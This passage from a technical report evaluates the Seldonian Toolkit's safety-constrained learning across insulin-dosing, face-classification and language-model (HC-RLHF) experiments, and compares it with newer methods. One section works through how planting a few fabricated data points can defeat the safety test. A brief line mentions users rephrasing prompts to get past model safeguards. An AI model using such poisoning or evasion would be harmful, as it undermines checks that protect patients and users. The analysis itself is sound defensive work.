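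#### Estimating a new policy from old data

Trying out each new policy on a patient could be dangerous. The algorithm therefore uses *offline* reinforcement learning, which evaluates new policies using only data gathered under the old one. The standard method is *importance sampling*. It multiplies the result of each past day by a weight, which is the probability of that day's action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and averages the products:

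estimate = (1/n) Σ wᵢ rᵢ

Here n is the number of days, rᵢ is the score for day i and wᵢ is that day's weight. The new square has a third of the old area, so its values are three times as likely under the new policy. Days with values inside the new square get a weight of 3, and the rest get 0.

The estimate is right on average but can be far off in a single dataset. Suppose the patient has 30 days of data and the days inside the square have an average score of −5. If exactly ten days fall inside, the estimate is −5. If 13 happen to fall inside, the estimate is 3 × 13 × (−5) / 30 = −6.5, although the new policy is the same.

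Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Importance Sampling with Unequal Support*, removed this source of error by using the number of days that actually fell inside the new range. For the toolkit's example, their estimate is the average score of those days, which is −5 in both cases. They tested the method on a different simulated patient, with about 30 days of data in each of 2,433 trials. When the new range was much narrower than the old one, their method was far more accurate than ordinary importance sampling. The variance of the ordinary estimates approached 0.06, which is numerically about equal to the difference in average score between the best and worst settings.

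#### The two scores and the constraint

The simulator records glucose every three minutes. The main score penalizes readings above or below the target, and a second score penalizes only those below it. Both are averages over the day, and zero is the best possible value.

The printed formula for the penalty on low readings is wrong. It multiplies the distance below the target by 0.000000015, which would make the worst possible penalty about 0.000001. The code on the same page raises the distance to the fifth power when it calculates the worst score, which gives −29, and only this version fits the reported averages. With the fifth power, the penalty is about 1.2 for a reading of 70 mg/dL and about 6.9 for a reading of 54, so the scores depend heavily on the most dangerous readings.

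Under the doctor's ranges, the patient averaged −6.1 on the main score and −5.4 on the low-glucose score. The constraint requires the new policy to average at least −5.4 on the low-glucose score, with δ = 0.05. This is only roughly a limit on hypoglycemia, because the simulation stops if glucose falls below 36 or rises above 350, and the code then gives the rest of the day the worst value on both scores. If a day ends early because glucose is too high, the rest of that day is therefore scored as if glucose were very low.

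#### Results

The developers ran 100 trials at each of ten data sizes, up to 2,500 days. They simulated new data for every trial and checked each returned policy on another 2,000 simulated days, so the reference data was more independent than in the loan example. The comparison algorithm ran the same search without the constraint or the safety test.

The Seldonian algorithm began returning policies with about 15 days of data, and from about 1,000 days it returned one every time. None of these policies violated the constraint. With less than 50 days of data, they beat the old policy's main score of −6.1 and matched the scores of the unconstrained algorithm's policies. The unconstrained algorithm violated the constraint in some trials with up to 100 days of data.

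The earliest solutions rest on very little evidence. With 15 days of data, the safety test gets seven or eight days, of which two or three on average fall inside the new square. The t-test is unreliable with so few days, especially when the scores are skewed, as they are here. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) found that the t-test was too cautious when computing a lower bound from small samples with a few unusually high values. The insulin scores are skewed the other way, with many mild days and a few terrible ones. A small sample that misses the terrible days makes a policy look both better and more consistent than it is, so the test can be too lenient. The algorithm returned few policies from 15 days of data, so the absence of failures among them is only weak reassurance.

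A thousand days is nearly three years of data from one patient, whereas doctors usually adjust CR and CF every three to six months, as Thomas and Brunskill note. The unconstrained algorithm apparently stopped violating the constraint after about 100 days, so from then until about 1,000 days the safety test was sometimes rejecting policies that were probably safe, because the guarantee requires more data to confirm that they are.

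A real application would probably need even more data, because the developers gave the algorithm the threshold of −5.4, which they calculated from 5,000 simulated days, twice as many as the algorithm ever had. A doctor would have to estimate the old policy's average from the patient's own records. If the Engine bounded the old and new averages separately, as it does with two groups' positive rates, the combined margin would be almost twice as wide. The algorithm would then need about three and a half times as many days, assuming that scores vary equally under both policies. Testing the difference directly could avoid much of this increase.

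The example is also easy in two respects. Low glucose accounts for 5.4 of the 6.1 points of penalty in the main score, so a policy that improves the main score will usually satisfy the constraint. The developers acknowledge that the main score and the constraint's score are well aligned. They also chose this patient from the simulator's 30 because the patient's glucose was less volatile. For many of the others, glucose reached impossible values within hours under every reasonable setting, and the developers expected the method to be ineffective for those patients. This is hard to reconcile with their closing claim that the method works for the simulator's other patients.

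The 2019 paper gives somewhat stronger evidence on safety. Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials, and their Seldonian algorithm never made low blood glucose more common. It found improvements with one to five months of data. Their unconstrained algorithm often made low glucose more common, even though its objective penalized low glucose. Both experiments used simulated patients, and the researchers present both as demonstrations, not as methods ready for treatment.

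### A deep network

Training a large neural network under constraints is slow, so the Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial J* describes how to train the whole network on the candidate data in the usual way and then retrain only its last layer under the constraint. The developers tried this on 23,700 photographs of faces, using a network that classifies each face as male or female. The constraint required the accuracy for one sex to be at least 80% of the accuracy for the other, with δ = 0.05.

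The original network was 86% accurate on the safety data. Retraining the last layer took less than ten seconds, and the new model passed the safety test. The limit is loose, since a model that is correct for 95% of men and 77% of women would satisfy it.

The developers also ran ten trials at each of six data sizes and reported that the shortcut performed as well as training the whole network under the constraint, with no violations. They have since withdrawn the comparison because the plotted data sizes excluded the large amount of data already used to train the shortcut's network. The library also resampled the trial datasets from all the photographs, including those used to train the network, so the safety data were not fully separate from the training data.

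## Deciding whether to rely on the toolkit

In the loan, grades and insulin experiments, the developers checked each model on data from the same source as its training data. After deployment, a model's data may come from a different source. The Seldonian Toolkit's overview lists a match between training and deployment data as one of several conditions that a user has to meet before relying on the guarantee.

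### Conditions in deployment

The toolkit's guarantees assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the training data. The developers' example is a model that is fair in Los Angeles but not in New York. Suppose a model flags 40% of low-income applicants as high credit risks and 10% of everyone else. In Los Angeles, half of the women who apply and 40% of the men have low incomes, so the model flags 25% of women and 22% of men, a gap of 3 points that is well within a 15-point limit. In New York, the low-income shares are 80% and 20%, so the same model flags 34% of women and 16% of men, a gap of 18 points. More data from Los Angeles would not reveal the problem.

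Later research relaxes this condition. At the ICLR conference in 2022, Giguere, Metevier and colleagues presented a method for training classifiers on one city's data so that they remain fair in a city with different demographics. Other work covers reinforcement learning in environments that change over time. The Seldonian Toolkit's home page describes both, but the developers say that the toolkit includes neither, and the changelog lists no such addition.

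The data must also be free of tampering. The developers warn that an adversary who alters even a few points can make a Seldonian algorithm "extremely unsafe", particularly in reinforcement learning. Suppose daily scores lie between 0 and 1, and a new policy always takes an action that the old policy took once in a thousand days. Importance sampling gives each day with that action a weight of 1,000. If someone plants five such days with perfect scores among 1,000 days of safety data, the t-test gives 95% confidence that the new policy averages more than 1.3, even though no score can exceed 1. In classification every row has the same weight, so a few false rows do less damage. Researchers have developed defenses against corrupted data, but these are not in the toolkit either.

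All existing Seldonian algorithms train in one batch and do not update a model as new data arrive. A lender could rerun the Engine every month. Even with new data each time, though, the chance of getting at least one model that violates a constraint can reach 46% over a year at δ = 0.05.

A user also needs a fallback for when the Engine returns "No Solution Found". A new lender with no existing way of judging applications does not have one. Newer methods with similar aims have the same requirement, since they start from an acceptable existing policy.

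Finally, the guarantee covers only the harms that the user has specified. A lender who limits the gap between men and women gets no protection from, or warning about, a model that turns away older applicants. Some harms are also hard to write as a formula. Hoag and colleagues mention a chess-playing robot that broke a child's finger, and argue that users should still be able to rule out such behavior. One option in the overview is to let people label examples of bad behavior, which would help with harms that are hard to define but not with those nobody has thought of.

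### Conformal policy control

Some newer methods limit risk in other ways. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a policy that is already safe enough and a new policy trained by any method. The toolkit would accept or reject the new policy as a whole. Their method instead limits how far the new policy can depart from the safe one:

π_β(a | x) ∝ min(π_new(a | x), β × π_safe(a | x))

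Here π(a | x) is the probability that a policy takes action a in situation x, and β is the cap. The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the safe policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the new policy chooses among them with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. With β = 2, the formula gives 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, which become 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 after rescaling. If the third action causes harm 40% of the time and the others never do, the risk of harm is 4% under the safe policy, 32% under the new policy and 20% under the restricted policy.

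The method chooses the cap β by starting near the safe policy and raising β step by step. At each step, it estimates the restricted policy's risk by reweighting data from earlier policies, then adds an allowance for the next, unseen case. It stops before the total exceeds the user's tolerance α. A user can change α without retraining. The theory also covers repeated rounds of updating, which the toolkit does not handle.

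The guarantee limits the *average* risk over all the datasets that the user might have collected, so it neither implies a Seldonian guarantee nor follows from one. With a tolerance of 5%, half of those datasets could lead to a policy with a 10% risk and half to a policy with none. With a Seldonian algorithm and δ = 0.05, at most 5% of datasets could lead to a risk above 5%. But the algorithm doesn't limit how harmful the policies from those few datasets are, so its average risk could be almost 10%.

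High-probability guarantees tend to need more data. Prinster and colleagues tested a related method that limits average risk. They used it to remove doubtful claims from medical answers and so limit the share of false ones. It kept at least as many true claims as the other methods they tested, including Learn Then Test, which gives a high-probability guarantee. It often kept many more.

Conformal policy control has approximations of its own. The proof adds to α a small term that depends on how much β would change if one data point were replaced. The proof also requires exact weights, which take too much computation, so the researchers estimated them. The situations the policy faces must still come from a stable distribution. The method suits someone who already has a working policy and wants to adopt a new one gradually, while someone who needs high confidence in one particular model would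 get more from the toolkit.

### Learning and testing on the same data

Splitting the data is expensive, because the safety test can use only part of it. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, avoid some of this cost with a method whose name stands for "safe noisy policy learning". It chooses from a finite list of candidate policies:

1. It computes a lower bound on each candidate's results from the whole dataset.
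2. It adds random noise to the bounds and to the pass mark, and keeps a limited number of candidates that pass.
3. It tests the remaining candidates on the same data, at a stricter error level.
4. It returns the best one that passes, or the existing policy if none does.

The noise makes it legitimate to reuse the data. Replacing any one row can barely change which candidates remain, so the selection depends very little on chance patterns in the sample. The stricter error level accounts for the remaining dependence. With the noise setting in the researchers' experiments, an allowed error of 10% becomes about 8% in the final test.

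Cho and colleagues tested SNPL on data from a technology company that wanted to choose which users to text. The aim was to retain more users without raising message costs by more than 50%. There were 2,949 candidate policies. With about 12,000 observations and bounds valid at any sample size, SNPL returned a new policy in 99% of runs. The best of the other methods, which included three versions of data splitting, did so in 34%. No policy that SNPL returned violated the constraints.

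The advantage depends on the problem. In this dataset, the differences between policies were tiny compared with the noise. On synthetic data with clearer differences and 2,500 candidates, SNPL returned a new policy in 20% of runs, while data splitting did so in 51% when it used a quarter of the data for selection.

SNPL still requires some data splitting. The researchers used most of the company's roughly 1.2 million observations to build the list of candidates, which left about 13,000 for the safety test. The toolkit searches over a model's continuous weights, so a user would have to train a set of models on separate data before SNPL could choose among them.

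They found that with 500 observations or fewer, and bounds that rely on a normal approximation, up to 44% of the policies returned by one version of data splitting violated the constraints, compared with a nominal error level of 10%. This version used three quarters of the data for selection, leaving at most 125 observations for the test. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 10% applies to all runs and the 44% only to runs that returned a new policy, but the researchers also expected the approximation to be poor with so little data. The toolkit's t-test relies on a similar approximation.

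### Language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies a Seldonian safety test to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to produce responses that people prefer. The paper's version, HC-RLHF, uses people's comparisons between pairs of responses to train a reward model, which scores helpfulness, and a cost model, which scores harmfulness.

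The researchers then train the language model to earn high rewards while keeping a pessimistic estimate of its average cost below a limit τ. Afterwards, they have it respond to held-out prompts and score the responses with the cost model. HC-RLHF returns the language model only if the t-test's upper bound on the average cost is at most τ.

HC-RLHF was tested in 30 trials on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using resampled training sets of 1,000 prompts and δ = 0.1. It returned a model in every trial, and none violated the constraint. At 95% confidence, this puts the true failure rate below about 9.5%, just under δ. HC-RLHF was also used to train a model with three billion parameters under five increasingly strict limits, once each, and met all five. Safe RLHF, an earlier method with no safety test, failed the two strictest. In a separate comparison on 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's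 response less harmful 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties.

The guarantee is narrower than these results suggest because it limits the average cost, not the number of harmful responses. If 95% of responses have a cost of −4 and 5% are very harmful, with a cost of 20, the average is −2.8, so the model still satisfies a limit of zero.

The zero point is also arbitrary. The cost model learns only which of two responses people found more harmful, so adding the same constant to every cost wouldn't change how well it fits those comparisons. Safe RLHF has extra training terms that push costs up for harmful responses and down for harmless ones, but Chittepu and colleagues left these out. Anyone using the method would have to check the cost scores against human judgments before choosing τ.

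The guarantee also depends on prompts staying the same after training. People break this condition when they rephrase a request to get around a model's safeguards, and the researchers leave that problem to future work.

HC-RLHF shows that the Seldonian *framework* can be used with language models, but it is not evidence that the toolkit can. Austin Hoag, the toolkit's former lead engineer, co-wrote the paper, but its main text does not mention the toolkit, and the team released its own code.

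### Releases and documentation

The toolkit's developers released new versions regularly for about 18 months. The *seldonian-experiments* page on piwheels, a site that packages Python software for Raspberry Pi computers, lists 22 versions of the Experiments library. Ten came out between July and November 2022, eleven in 2023, and the last, version 0.2.5, on 14 January 2024.

The Engine has a similar record. PyPI, the main index of Python packages, lists it under the title *Core library for Seldonian algorithms*. One copy of that page shows version 0.8.9, and another shows 0.8.10. The package directory Libraries.io, under the same title, listed version 0.8.11 by 8 January 2024.

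No later release or commit was found for either library. This does not prove that development stopped, because piwheels last updated its page on the day version 0.2.5 came out. A prospective user can check the current release history and the code repository for newer work.

All of these versions are pre-releases under the project's numbering rule because they begin with 0. Updates have also changed how the libraries work. For example, after the developers removed the Engine's option for adding an intercept column, they had to change the Experiments library to match. It is therefore safer to record which versions of the two libraries have been tested together, and to avoid upgrading only one.

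The documentation has not kept up with the code. The Seldonian Toolkit's "Coming soon" page still lists features planned for spring 2023, some of which the Engine now has:

| Feature | Status on older pages | Status in the changelog or Engine documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Random forests | Not supported | Added |
| Weighted importance sampling | Planned for spring 2023 | Added |
| Automatic choice of data split | Planned for spring 2023 | Available |
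| Hoeffding's inequality | Planned for spring 2023 | Not listed |
| Faster differentiation with the JAX library | Planned for spring 2023 | Not listed |

The Seldonian Toolkit's changelog is a better guide to what the software can do than the home page and the overview, whose information on random forests is older. However, the changelog's entries have no dates. An older site from the same laboratory is further out of date. There, the researchers still hope to release a software library, "hopefully January".

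The overview's passage on batch training also misstates the guarantee, giving the maximum probability of undesirable behavior as 1 − δ when it should be δ. With δ = 0.05, a reader who took this literally would expect a failure rate of up to 95%.

### Evidence of use

In their 2023 paper, Hoag and colleagues reported that six groups of computer science graduate students at the developers' university were applying the toolkit to different problems and giving feedback. This shows that people other than the developers could use the software, but not that anyone adopted it independently.

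A search found no papers by outside researchers that use the toolkit's code, though a single search could easily miss some. No deployment in a company, hospital or public agency was found either. The home page describes loans, insulin dosing and sepsis treatment as possible applications but names no organization that uses the toolkit for them.

No figures were found for downloads, repository activity or citations. Download counts would be weak evidence of use, because automated systems download packages too. The toolkit's packages are named seldonian-engine and seldonian-experiments, and the packages called "seldonian" and "fair-seldonian" are unrelated. ClickPy, a site that tracks Python package downloads, lists Hoag as the author of the Experiments library, and he has since moved to Sony AI. An organization that plans to depend on the toolkit should find out who maintains it now, or be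 ready to maintain its own copy.

Citations of the 2019 *Science* paper measure interest in the theory rather than use of the toolkit. Prinster and colleagues cite that paper but wrote and released their own code. Cho and colleagues adapted an earlier data-splitting method by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh for their comparison, and they cite neither the toolkit nor the *Science* paper.
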